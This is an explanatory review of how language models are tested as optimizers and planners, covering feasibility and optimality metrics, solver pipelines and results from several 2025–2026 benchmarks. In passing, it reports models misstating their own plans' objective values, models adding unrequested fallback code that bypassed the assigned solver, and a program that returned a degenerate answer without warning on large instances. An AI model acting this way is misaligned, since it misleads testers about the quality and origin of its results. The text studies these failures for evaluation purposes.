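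A test also needs a tolerance for error in the model's own answers, and the size of that tolerance can change the feasibility rate considerably. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to find the point closest to a target while satisfying several constraints, one of them an equation. The model had up to five attempts with feedback. With an allowed error of 0.001 in the equation, 93.3% of its answers were feasible for problems with 30 variables and 13.3% for problems with 60, and a looser tolerance raised these rates.

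In another of their tasks, the models divided a fixed amount of transmission power among channels. On the smaller problems, many infeasible answers resembled the optimal allocation but used slightly too much power. A loose tolerance would count such an answer as feasible, and the answer could then score better than the true optimum because it uses more power than is available.

A solver's report that a plan is optimal is only as reliable as the solver. A certificate of optimality contains a feasible plan and a proof that no better plan exists, so a separate, simpler program can check the result without repeating the search. For the workshop, the proof can use the total hours of work. The jobs need 9 machine-hours, and two machines provide at most 2T hours by the finishing time T, so 9 ≤ 2T. T is therefore at least 4.5, which rounds up to 5 in whole hours. To check this proof, a program only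 has to verify the addition and the rounding.

Linear programs have certificates of the same kind. The solver supplies a multiplier for each constraint, and the checker adds up the constraints weighted by these multipliers to get the bound. A branch-and-bound certificate must also list every case and justify each one the solver discarded, so it can become very long. Another option is to add "finish by hour 4" as a constraint and certify that the new problem has no solution. Some solvers can write such proofs, but commercial integer-programming solvers generally do not, and Tso and colleagues rely on Gurobi's own result.

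Without a certificate, a tester can solve the problem again with a second solver. Sharma and Sharma did this for SCHEDBench's library values, using Google's constraint solver, CP-SAT. The models' plans can also reveal errors. If a plan passes the validator and beats the reference by more than the tolerance, either the reference is wrong or the validator is missing a rule.

### The gap and the two optimality rates

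For a cost or a finishing time, the optimality gap is how far the plan's value lies above the optimum, as a share of the optimum. When higher values are better, it is how far the value lies below. A production plan that earns $950 when the best possible profit is $1,000 has a gap of 5%. Tso and colleagues divide by the absolute value of the optimum so that the formula also works for negative values. If the optimum is zero, the gap is undefined and the tester has to report the plain difference instead.

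The percentage gap also depends on where the measurement starts. If the workshop opens at 8:00 and the tester enters finishing times on a 24-hour clock, plan Q ends at 14 and the optimal plan at 13. The gap shrinks from 20% to 7.7%, although plan Q still finishes one hour later than the optimal plan.

A tester then chooses a tolerance and counts the feasible plans that fall within it. The near-optimal share is this count divided by the number of feasible plans. The joint optimality rate is the same count divided by the total number of problems, which equals the feasibility rate multiplied by the near-optimal share. If a model returns feasible plans for 60 of 100 problems and 30 of those plans are near-optimal, its near-optimal share is 50% and its joint optimality rate is 30%.

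Averages of objective values should exclude infeasible plans. Suppose a model answers the workshop problem twice, once with Q and once with R. The stated finishing times are 6 and 4, and the optimum is 5, so the gaps are +20% and −20%, which average to zero. The model would appear to schedule perfectly, although Q finishes later than necessary and R is impossible. Breaking a rule often improves the objective, so such errors won't reliably cancel out over a large test set.

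### ConstraintBench: 200 problems in ten domains

Tso and colleagues tested whether models can solve optimization problems directly, without a solver. A language model wrote business scenarios, and Gurobi solved each one. The benchmark has 20 problems in each of ten domains, including job-shop scheduling, vehicle routing and investment portfolios. (They have also built a generator of altered problems, which these results do not use.)

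Six models each had one attempt at every problem and had to return their decisions in a fixed format. A program checked every constraint and recalculated the objective value from the decisions. Answers the program could not read counted as infeasible. A feasible plan counted as optimal if its objective value was within 0.1% of Gurobi's. "Average quality" in the table is 100% minus the average gap, computed over feasible plans only.

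| Model | Feasibility rate | Average quality | Near-optimal share | Joint optimality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 24.8% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 16.8% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 43.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 94.8% | 19.1% | 8.5% |

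Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility, rather than optimality, is the main bottleneck. Feasible plans average 89 to 96% of the optimum, which supports this conclusion. But even for GPT-5.2-pro, more than half of the feasible plans fall outside the 0.1% tolerance for near-optimality. The models therefore fail on a large share of the problems at both stages, first in finding a feasible plan and then in getting close enough to the optimum.

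An average quality of 95% is also less impressive than it sounds because, as Tso and colleagues point out, simple methods come close to the optimum on many hard problems, and most of the difficulty lies in closing the remaining gap. In the workshop, a scheduler who always gives the longest remaining job to the machine that becomes free first produces plan P without any search. Running a simple rule like this on the same problems shows how much of a model's score requires planning ability.

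### The same plans under different tolerances

The results vary enormously by domain. Each row in the next table covers 120 answers, 20 from each of the six models.

| Domain | Feasible plans | Within 0.1% | Within 1% | Within 5% | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 102 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 100 | 68 | 87 | 96 | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | 95 | 13 | 44 | 65 | 1.16% |
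| Job-shop scheduling | 92 | 41 | 41 | 64 | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 85 | 51 | 62 | 80 | 0.00% |
| Portfolio | 80 | 12 | 34 | 76 | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 50 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 32 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 0.00% |
| Project planning | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.04% |

In facility location, the model decides which warehouses or service centres to open and which customers each one serves. The models returned 102 feasible plans, the most in any domain, but none came within 0.1% of the optimum. The joint optimality rate is therefore 0% at a tolerance of 0.1%, but 23% (28 out of 120) for the same plans at a tolerance of 5%. A report that gives only one of these rates leaves out much of the result.

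Tso and colleagues suggest that the models opened cheap facilities and assigned nearby customers to them. That gives a reasonable plan, but reaching the optimum requires balancing fixed costs, running costs and capacity more precisely.

There may also be a problem with the reference solutions. The printed formulation allows several facilities to share one customer's demand, but the sample prompt requires exactly one facility per customer. If Gurobi solved the version with sharing, its optimum may be cheaper than any plan the models were allowed to return. This might help explain why even the best plan was 0.80% above the reference. Running Gurobi's solutions through the validator used for the models would show whether the two versions differ.

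In production mix, the model decides how many units of each product to make. The constraints hardly interact, and 68 of the 100 feasible plans were within 0.1% of the optimum. The joint optimality rate rose from 57% at the strict tolerance to 80% at 5%, so the choice of tolerance matters much less than in facility location.

Crew assignment is difficult because each worker's hours affect coverage, workload balance and qualification rules at once. Only one of the 120 plans was feasible, and its gap from the optimum was 7.04%. One plan is too few to judge how well models optimize crew assignments.

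In job-shop scheduling, raising the tolerance from 0.1% to 1% made no difference. One likely reason is that finishing times are often whole numbers. In the workshop, a plan that ends at hour 6 would count as near-optimal only if the tolerance were at least 20%.

### Broken rules and false totals

Tso and colleagues counted 4,314 constraint violations in the 1,200 answers. Almost two thirds came from project planning (1,412) and crew assignment (1,346). In project planning, the usual error was giving a task too little time, and it occurred in all models and nearly all problems.

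They attribute this to the models misunderstanding durations, but a disagreement about how to count periods could produce the same error. A model may schedule a three-period task from period 1 to period 3, counting both ends, while a validator that subtracts the start from the finish gets only two periods. When every model makes the same error, the tester should check the wording of the problem first.

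Another 691 violations came from bin packing, mostly because the models used bins that did not exist. Vehicle routing, portfolio and shift scheduling problems produced 615. The models generally handled these problems correctly but missed particular rules, such as delivery windows, minimum investments in a group of assets, or rest between shifts. Facility location and order fulfilment had 105 violations, often because a plan slightly exceeded a budget. The remaining 145 did not fit any of these groups. One error can cause many violations in a single plan, so these counts do not show how many plans each kind of error made infeasible.

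The models also reported objective values for their own plans, and 150 of the 1,200 reported values were wrong. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a correct assignment but stated 2.3 times its true objective value. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made the most errors, 34 in 200 problems, some of them from writing a return as 105.7 instead of 0.1057. A system that uses these reported values to choose between plans could therefore choose the worse plan.

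### When each model is averaged over different problems

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest average quality on ConstraintBench, but each model's average covers only the problems for which it found a feasible plan. In vehicle routing, where the median gap is almost 10%, GPT-5.2 found feasible plans for 16 of 20 problems and Opus 4.6 for only 2. Opus 4.6's average excludes the other 18, so it includes far fewer routes with large gaps than GPT-5.2's.

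This selection effect is probably small here. Among domains with more than one feasible plan, the two with the largest gaps supply 26% of GPT-5.2's feasible plans and 20% of Opus 4.6's. By a rough estimate, this difference in shares explains about half a point of the 2.2-point difference in average quality. Opus 4.6 may also have solved easier problems within each domain, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

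The effect is much stronger in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026). Thirteen models attempted the same 300 SCHEDBench scheduling problems without a solver. GPT-5.5 found feasible schedules for 57.0% of them, with a median gap of 36.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 found feasible schedules for 4.7%, with a median gap of 18.3%.

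GPT-5.5 ranks seventh by median gap, although it solved more than twice as many problems as any other model. GPT-5.4 ranks third with only one feasible schedule. Sharma and Sharma warn that the medians may reflect different sets of problems. Averaging over each model's own feasible plans is still common, and *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes it as the field's evaluation protocol.

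A fair comparison of two models' optimality gaps uses only the problems for which both found a feasible plan. Suppose model A has a gap of 0% on an easy problem and 20% on a hard one, while model B solves only the easy problem, with a gap of 0%. B looks better because its average gap is 0% and A's is 10%, but they are equal on the problem both solved. The shared set can be small. Opus 4.6 found only 14 feasible schedules, so it can share at most 14 problems with GPT-5.5, and those are likely to be easy ones. The feasibility rates and joint optimality rates should appear beside the comparison because they cover all the problems.

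Murray and colleagues avoid the selection effect by using a score from the International Planning Competition. A plan's score is the best known cost divided by its own cost, and an unsolved problem scores zero. Their optimal planner produced only optimal plans, so its average gap would have been zero. But its average score was 0.42 because it often ran out of time. A planner that returned the best plan it had found within 30 minutes scored 0.93.

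The score is also low when plans are feasible but very poor. In a domain about scheduling research work, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that solved every problem but scored only 0.11, meaning its plans were roughly nine times as long as the best known ones. However, an average of 0.5 could mean either optimal plans for half of the problems and none for the rest, or plans for all of them that are twice as long as the best known ones.

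### Executable, goal-reaching and optimal plans

A plan can also stop short of the goal, in which case its quality doesn't matter. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, tested models on 2,296 small workflow problems, in which a model has to request information and call software tools in the right order. His system, NL2Flow, checks separately whether the plan can run, whether it reaches the goal, and whether it is as short as the shortest plan found by an optimal planner called K*.

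The best model, Llama-3.1-405B, produced an executable plan for 91% of the solvable problems, a plan that reached the goal for 85% and an optimal plan for 69%. So 6% of its answers were executable but missed the goal, and another 16% reached it in more steps than necessary. All of these problems could be solved in 8 steps or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about long plans.

A smaller model, Llama-3.3-70B, came first only when Kang included the unsolvable problems, with scores of 80%, 77% and 64%. It was better at recognising that no plan existed.

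### Results from newer models

Newer versions have superseded all the models tested in ConstraintBench, so its percentages no longer describe the best available systems. On SCHEDBench's 1,132 scheduling problems, GPT-5.5 found feasible schedules for 55.9% without a solver, and the second-best model did so for 29.5%. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the job-shop problems but only 4% of the hardest problems in one family of project-scheduling tasks. These rates are not directly comparable with ConstraintBench's, because SCHEDBench has different problems and used the models' default reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.0% on ConstraintBench and 8.9% on SCHEDBench.

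On a subset of 470 problems in plain wording, GPT-5.5's schedules had a median gap of 4.3% and a mean gap of 747.1%. Most of its feasible schedules were close to the best known value, but a few were extremely poor. Some SCHEDBench problems minimise penalty points, and a small reference value can make the gap enormous. For example, a schedule with 100 penalty points has a gap of 9,900% if the reference value is 1. Both figures are needed because the median hides the few poor schedules and the mean hides the good ones.

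A feasible schedule can be easy to find when there is no deadline. Running all three workshop jobs one after another on M1 breaks no rule, but it takes 9 hours, a gap of 80%. On the 300 problems above, Qwen3.5-27B had a median gap of 395.8%, so its typical feasible schedule took almost five times as long as the best known one. Running almost everything in sequence could produce a gap that large.

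When GPT-5.5 wrote code for the CP-SAT solver on the same 300 problems, its feasibility rate fell slightly, from 57.0% to 53.3%, but its median gap fell from 36.7% to 0.0%. A test of feasibility alone would therefore have favoured the answers written without a solver, even though at most 29% of them came within 36% of the best known value. With the solver, at least 26% of all answers matched that value or came very close.

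Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OPT-Engine* that the accuracy of frontier models reasoning only in text became severely limited as problems grew, while answers computed with Gurobi stayed much more accurate. Training can help with particular kinds of problem. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* reports average gaps from the optimum of 1.03% to 8.20% on seven problem types after training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer them directly.

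Other recent benchmarks measure related abilities. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems that have constraints but no objective. GPT-5.5 answered 66.9% correctly on its own and 80.9% when it could run Python code and general-purpose solvers. *FrontierOR* (2026) includes newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but asks them to write optimization algorithms instead of plans. It scores feasibility and solution quality separately, and all twelve models scored lower on both measures when tested on its hard problems.

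## Testing the connection between the language model and the solver

When GPT-5.5 wrote code for CP-SAT on 300 SCHEDBench problems, it still failed to produce a feasible schedule for 46.7% of them. The failure rate doesn't show whether the code crashed, the solver ran out of time or the schedule broke a rule, and each fault needs a different fix. Solver compatibility requires a solver to parse, accept and run the model's output, and a program to read the solver's answer back as a plan. A tester can measure each of these steps separately.

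### Five stages from text to plan

| Stage | The output passes if | An error that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | a parser can read it as a program or formulation | a missing bracket |
| Acceptance | the solver loads it | a job with a duration, sent to a planner that does not handle time |
| Solving | the solver finishes with a status such as "optimal" | a formulation so large that the solver reaches its time limit |
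| Decoding | a program can turn the solver's values back into a plan | the solver numbers the machines 0 and 1, but the decoder expects 1 and 2 |
| Checking | the validator accepts the plan for the original problem | J3 overlaps with J2 on M2 |

If the model leaves out the workshop's overlap rule, the output passes the first four stages, and only the validator rejects plan R. If the model leaves out the objective instead, the error passes all five stages. The solver may return plan Q, which the validator accepts because it is feasible. Only a comparison with an independently computed optimum shows that the workshop will finish an hour later than necessary.

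Each stage's pass rate is the share of outputs reaching it that pass. For solvable problems, the feasibility rate is the product of the five pass rates. If each pass rate is 90%, only 59% of solvable problems end with a feasible plan.

When the solver returns "infeasible", there is no plan to decode, so the tester should record that status separately. The status is correct if the problem has no solution. If a solution exists, the formulation is probably too strict, which is a different fault from running out of time.

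A PDDL file that passes one tool may fail in another. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) check PDDL files with both VAL and Fast Downward, a widely used planner. They found that VAL gives more detailed error messages, but Fast Downward's translation step, which prepares the files for the search, is stricter. Some tools also support less of PDDL than others. PyPDDLEngine, the simulator in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), does not support actions with durations, so it could not run a correct PDDL file for the workshop.

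Time and memory limits also affect the solving rate. Laule and colleagues gave Fast Downward one minute and 4 GB per run, while Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB. The same formulation could time out under the first limits and pass under the second, so the solver, its version and its limits belong next to the pass rates.

### Where 106 planning problems failed

Laule and colleagues asked language models to write complete PDDL files for 106 problems in four domains. The English descriptions named the actions and objects but left out the preconditions and effects, which the models had to work out. Fast Downward then searched for a plan, and a simulator built from the original PDDL carried it out. The researchers recorded whether each attempt ended with invalid PDDL, valid PDDL but no plan, a plan that failed in the simulator, or a plan that solved the problem.

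Their system, PDDLCoder, lets a model use checking tools to revise its files. They compared it with adapted versions of two earlier systems, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, which follow fixed sequences of steps. The pass rates below are calculated from their counts.

| System and model | Valid PDDL | Planner found a plan | Plan solved the problem | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 106 of 106 | 104 of 106 | 95 of 104 | 89.6% |
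| PDDLCoder, Gemma 4 31b | 98 of 106 | 96 of 98 | 65 of 96 | 61.3% |
| PDDLCoder, Qwen 3.6 35b | 61 of 106 | 60 of 61 | 11 of 60 | 10.4% |
| NL2Plan, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 72 of 106 | 67 of 72 | 48 of 67 | 45.3% |
| VML_PDDL, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 54 of 106 | 50 of 54 | 37 of 50 | 34.9% |

In all five rows, the planner found a plan for more than 90% of the valid files. A plan from the planner is therefore weak evidence that the model described the problem correctly. With Qwen, the planner found plans for 60 of the 106 problems, but only 11 of those plans worked. Counting every plan found as a success would have given a success rate of 57% instead of 10%.

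Counting failures by cause also helps identify what to fix. NL2Plan failed on 34 problems because its PDDL was invalid, often because an action used a fact that the file had not defined, so better syntax checks should help. Gemma failed on 31 problems because the plans did not work in the simulator, which syntax checks would not have prevented.

Decoding can also add errors. PDDLCoder uses a language model to translate each plan into the simulator's action format. To test this translator, Laule and colleagues gave it plans made from the correct PDDL files, and 98.1% of the translated plans solved their problems, so about 2% of good plans may fail at this stage. Any test that uses a language model to decode plans needs a similar control.

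### CP-SynC-XL: three ways to write a solver program

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how the language a model writes its program in affects the result. Their benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, has 100 problems, including scheduling, packing and puzzles. For 58 of them, any solution that meets the constraints is enough, while the other 42 also have an objective. Each problem has many instances, or sets of input data. For example, the workshop with jobs of 4, 3 and 2 hours is one instance of a scheduling problem.

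The benchmark has 4,577 instances, but the main results cover only the 2,565 that the reference solver settled within 256 seconds. This selection may favour programs that call a solver, because it removes instances that are hard for solvers.

Three models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote programs by three routes:

- **Python:** the model designs the whole search itself and may use only Python's standard library.
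- **Python with OR-Tools:** the model states variables and constraints through Google's optimization library, and the library's CP-SAT solver does the search.
- **MiniZinc with OR-Tools:** the model states the problem in MiniZinc, a language made for constraint problems, and CP-SAT again does the search. The model also writes a small Python decoder.

Each program first had to run on a small instance and then finish a harder one within 30 seconds. If it failed either trial, the model received the error and could revise the program up to four times. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right in these trials. They then ran the program on all instances of its problem, with a limit of 256 seconds for each.

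An answer counts as "provided" if the program returns it in the required format within the time limit. It counts as "correct" if the verifier also accepts it. For problems with an objective, the verifier accepts only optimal answers. Fidelity is the number of correct answers divided by the number provided. The provided share minus the correct share is the share of instances that a program answers wrongly without warning.

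| Model and route (basic prompt) | Correct | Wrong without warning | No answer | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Python | 63.4% | 14.7% | 21.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OR-Tools | 70.2% | 8.4% | 21.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, MiniZinc | 52.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Python | 60.6% | 10.2% | 29.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OR-Tools | 71.6% | 10.0% | 18.4% | 87.8% |
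| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniZinc | 54.4% | 4.4% | 41.2% | 92.5% |

For both models, OR-Tools gave the most correct answers and MiniZinc gave the fewest wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same order, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The main results imply that it answered 18.7% of the instances wrongly in Python, while a later breakdown gives 28.8%.

Which route is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OR-Tools gives 18.0 percentage points more correct answers than MiniZinc, but also 4.1 points more wrong ones. If a missing answer does no harm, OR-Tools is the better choice unless one wrong answer does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as one correct answer does good.

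A validator makes OR-Tools more attractive. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 214 wrong answers with OR-Tools, 188 contradicted the reference statement of the problem, so a validator with the right rules would have detected them. Another 19 were feasible but not optimal, and a validator would have accepted those.

Some of the wrong answers may be due to unclear instructions. In a kidney-exchange problem, all three models marked an unmatched pair by linking it to itself, but the verifier did not accept this. Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to an ambiguous output format. This problem and a similar one account for 51 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 214 wrong answers. Without these two problems, its share of wrong answers with OR-Tools would fall from about 8% to about 6%.

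MiniZinc's many missing answers are harder to explain. Both solver routes use CP-SAT, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the models are less fluent in MiniZinc than in Python. Some MiniZinc programs did not compile, which fits this explanation. But most missing answers in the study were logged as timeouts, so the models may also have written MiniZinc formulations that were correct but slow to solve. The "provided" rate combines parsing, acceptance, solving and decoding, so it can't separate these causes.

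The researchers also had to keep the models on their assigned routes. Without an explicit ban, models often set their own time limits or added code that switched from CP-SAT to their own Python search on hard instances. A tester who missed this code would credit CP-SAT with answers that came from the Python search.

### Running one program on many instances

A program that solves one instance may fail on another. For a puzzle about packing squares into a larger square, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a Python program that searched properly on small instances, so it would have passed a test with one small instance. But if there were more than 34 squares, or the large square's side was longer than 90, the program put every square in the same corner and returned that as its answer.

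CP-SynC-XL builds on *CP-SynC*, a smaller benchmark that used one instance per problem, which the reference model could solve within 30 seconds. CP-SynC-XL has a median of 60 instances per problem. The researchers took instances from public collections where possible and generated instances of increasing size for the other problems.

*FrontierOR* shows that testing a program on a single easy instance can miss many failures. Programs by Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, ran without error on a tiny instance for 99% of the 180 tasks. On the large instances, only 69% of the runs gave a feasible solution, and 60% came within 1% of the reference value. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 93%, 34% and 29%.

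Adding instances does not make up for having too few problems, because the same program is used for every instance of a problem. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 377 wrong answers in Python, 120 came from two programs, one of them the square-packing program. A single correction to either program could noticeably change the overall score, so the tester should also report how many programs were correct on all their instances.

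### How requests for speed led to wrong bounds

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that also asked for efficiency, for example through tighter bounds or a better search order. The typical speed-up was only 3 to 12%. On the two Python-based routes, 40 to 63% of the instances solved with both prompts ran more slowly with the new one.

For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correct share and fidelity changed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But with OR-Tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's correct share fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and its fidelity fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

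A bound can speed up a solver by ruling out values that no good solution has, but a wrong bound also rules out the optimum. Suppose a model writes a program that divides the workshop's total work by two machines, rounds up, and requires the last job to end at exactly that hour. For the original workshop, the formula gives hour 5, and the program finds an optimal schedule. For three 4-hour jobs, the formula gives hour 6, but the best possible schedule ends at hour 8, so the solver reports that no schedule exists. The program also fails when M2 goes out of service, because it still requires the last job to end at hour 5 and the optimum has moved to hour 6.

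GPT-5.3-Codex made almost exactly this mistake in a bus-driver problem. The input included a lower bound on the number of shifts, and the program written for speed fixed the number at that bound and dropped the objective. The share of instances it solved correctly fell from 75% to 8%. In another problem, which minimizes the number of pressings made from a set of templates, the model limited some variables using a rule it had not proved. The rule excluded the true optimum on some instances, and the share solved correctly fell from 100% to 43%.

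Other programs failed because the additions made them too large. For a puzzle about connecting pairs of numbers, GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc file grew from 40 lines to 156. The share of correct answers fell from 100% to zero, mostly because the solver could not load the file in time.

Some additions helped. When GPT-5.3-Codex used MiniZinc's built-in constraint for circular routes, its programs typically ran 5.5 times as fast, and none became noticeably less accurate. Programs with hand-derived bounds became slightly more accurate on average for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and less accurate for DeepSeek-V3.2, seemingly depending on whether the bounds were correct. A tester can check a bound by solving small instances with and without it; if the optimal values differ, the bound is wrong.

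### Sending error messages back to the model

When an output fails at one of the stages, a system can send the error message back to the model and ask for a correction, repeating this until the output passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed one such design, LLM-Modulo, in 2024. It treats a language model as an approximate source of knowledge and uses external verifiers to check the model's proposals (Kumar and Cohen, 2026, *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*).

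How much such a loop helps depends largely on what the messages contain. In CP-SynC-XL, they covered only crashes, wrongly formatted output and timeouts. With OR-Tools and the basic prompt, revisions raised accuracy across the three models from 43.5% to 47.1%. Almost all of the gain came from programs that had not worked at all before. A missing constraint produces no error message, so the model gets no feedback to act on.

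Göbel and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, work on 102 Blocksworld problems in a simulator. The model chose one action at a time, saw the resulting state after each one and could start again from the beginning. For comparison, the same model wrote complete plans and tried again from scratch whenever a validator rejected one. Both methods had 180 seconds per problem.

The step-by-step version solved 68 problems (66.7%) and the version with complete plans solved 65 (63.7%). With one run per problem, a difference of three problems could easily be due to chance. The step-by-step version also used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. Fast Downward, working from the same PDDL files, solved 87 problems.

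The simulator's feedback showed whether an action was possible, but not whether it brought the goal closer. The step-by-step version stopped early on six problems because the model classified them as unsolvable, but the other version solved four of them. Göbel and colleagues think that adding a measure of the distance to the goal might make the feedback more useful, but they have not tested this.

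In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent messages from a validator and the Fast Downward planner back to models that wrote PDDL problem files. For example, if a file for a delivery problem leaves out the road between two places, the file parses but the truck can't move, and the planner's message helps the model find the missing fact.

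Most of the improvement, however, came from training the models on correct examples beforehand. For Llama 3.1-8B, the planner found plans for 9.7% of the parseable files before training, 80.1% after training and 80.7% with up to five rounds of feedback added. Multiplying these rates by the parsing rates gives 7.4%, 68.6% and 68.5% of all problems, so by this measure feedback made almost no difference for this model.

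Those products are approximate because the paper's figures are not fully consistent. The paper reports that, with feedback, 81.2% of all test problems led to plans that agreed with the reference plans, but that can't be true if only 68.5% led to any plan. On either reading of that figure, feedback added little for Llama. It helped GPT-OSS-20B more, raising the solved share of parseable files from 29.7% to 37.6%, but this only made up for the model's drop during training.

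PDDLCoder gives the model more kinds of feedback and lets it choose which to use. The model can check syntax, run the planner or ask a second language model to review the plan. The reviewer sees the English description and the plan but not the PDDL, so the model's formulation cannot mislead the reviewer. The system allows up to 50 steps and rejects any edit that contains a syntax error.

With DeepSeek v4 Flash, removing the reviewer lowered the number of solved problems from 95 to 73, and removing the syntax checks and the planner as well lowered it to 68. The reviewer helped most in a domain where a robot sorts rings on pegs, raising the success rate from 40% to 93%. Many PDDL files for this domain let the robot take a ring from underneath another, which the description implicitly ruled out. A version that used the same tools in a fixed order solved 60 problems, although it also had different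 limits on the number of attempts.

Not every model could use the feedback. Llama 4 Scout produced valid PDDL for only 7 of the 106 problems, and often repeated the same invalid edit until it ran out of steps. The reviewer is also a language model, so its approval doesn't prove that a plan works. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

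The largest gain came from feedback by an exact checker. On *FrontierOR*'s 50 hardest tasks, automated systems revised each program up to 20 times, using a list of the constraints its solution violated, its running time, and its gap from a reference solution. On instances not used for feedback, the best system raised the share of feasible solutions from 65% to 96% and the share within 1% of the reference value from 54% to 80%. The second gain may be harder to reproduce because a user may have a constraint checker but no reference solution.

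These systems did better on the instances that supplied the feedback than on the others, so the final test needs new instances. The best system reached 100% feasibility on the instances that supplied the feedback. The tester should also report the number of attempts, because a system that succeeds on its first attempt is more useful than one that needs twenty.

Messages can also improve later plans. Kumar and Cohen replayed a model's plans for practice problems, found the first illegal step in each and added the correct list of legal actions at that point to the prompt. With corrections from 60 practice problems, DeepSeek V3 produced plans without illegal steps for 89% of new problems in a small grid with two rooms. The best alternative method reached 59%. The corrections were 2,000 characters long, while using 20,000 characters of complete example solutions resulted in 21%. The model did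 not need a verifier during the final test.

### Should the model use a solver at all?

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that language models should write solvers instead of plans. The solver can be a PDDL description for an existing planner, the problem-specific parts of a search program, or a program that directly solves every problem of one kind. People can test the solver once and then reuse it without calling the language model again, whereas a model that writes plans repeats the whole effort for every new problem.

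They also say that most systems that write PDDL use VAL only to check syntax, so a missing precondition can go unnoticed. These systems usually accept each correction without checking whether it improves on the previous version. They also have trouble when some information, such as the response from a payment service, becomes available only while the plan is running.

The results from PDDLCoder support part of this case. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% of the problems by writing plans directly and 89.6% through PDDLCoder. The direct approach failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem. But PDDLCoder used about 70 times as many input tokens per problem. Writing plans directly also beat both older systems that used a planner, so a solver helps only if the model can reliably write valid input for it.

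The main evidence against relying on a solver comes from *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025), in which researchers trained a model to write solutions directly. They generated eight answers per problem and kept the best feasible one, which took about 10 seconds per problem on average. The model found feasible solutions for every test problem in six of seven problem types and for 94% in the seventh.

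The paper reports that the model can outperform systems that write a formulation and call a solver, particularly on large problems. It also reports better results than Gurobi on routing problems given equal time. On routes with 70 to 100 stops, the model's average gap was 1.34%, compared with 3.59% for OR-Tools. A solver that is slow to find good solutions may therefore be a poor choice when a plan is due within seconds.

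The model still depended on solvers in other ways. Specialized solvers produced the solutions in its training data, which had 500,000 examples per problem type, and keeping the best feasible answer out of eight requires a program that checks feasibility. When the model gave only one answer per problem, 80% of its answers were feasible for delivery routes with limited vehicle capacity.

Its results for scheduling were weaker. In job-shop problems, the average gap from the schedules CP-SAT found within 300 seconds grew from 2.86% on small instances to 16.25% on large ones. New constraints could also be a problem, because a model trained only on schedules without outages would probably need new training examples to handle M2's outage, while the workshop's constraint program can handle it with one more constraint.

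## Checking that the solver was given the right problem

A solver's "optimal" status means only that the formulation it received has no better solution. Suppose a language model writes the constraint program for the workshop but leaves out M2's outage from hour 3 to hour 5. The solver returns a schedule that ends at hour 5, such as plan P, which is optimal for that program. But no feasible plan in the real workshop can end before hour 6.

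A validator that includes the outage would reject this schedule. But it checks one plan at a time, and a faulty formulation that produces a feasible plan today can produce an infeasible one when conditions change. If the workshop wants to reuse the formulation, the tester has to check it as well as the plan.

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a program runs but solves the wrong problem. Its benchmark, RetailOpt-190, has 190 problems about ordering, storing and selling goods, with many constraints that affect each other. The solver found a solution for 91.1% of the problems using programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2, but only one program (0.5%) came within 0.01% of the correct optimal value. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. The gap was smaller on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 shorter, easier problems, where 93.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave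 a solution and 60.1% gave the correct value.

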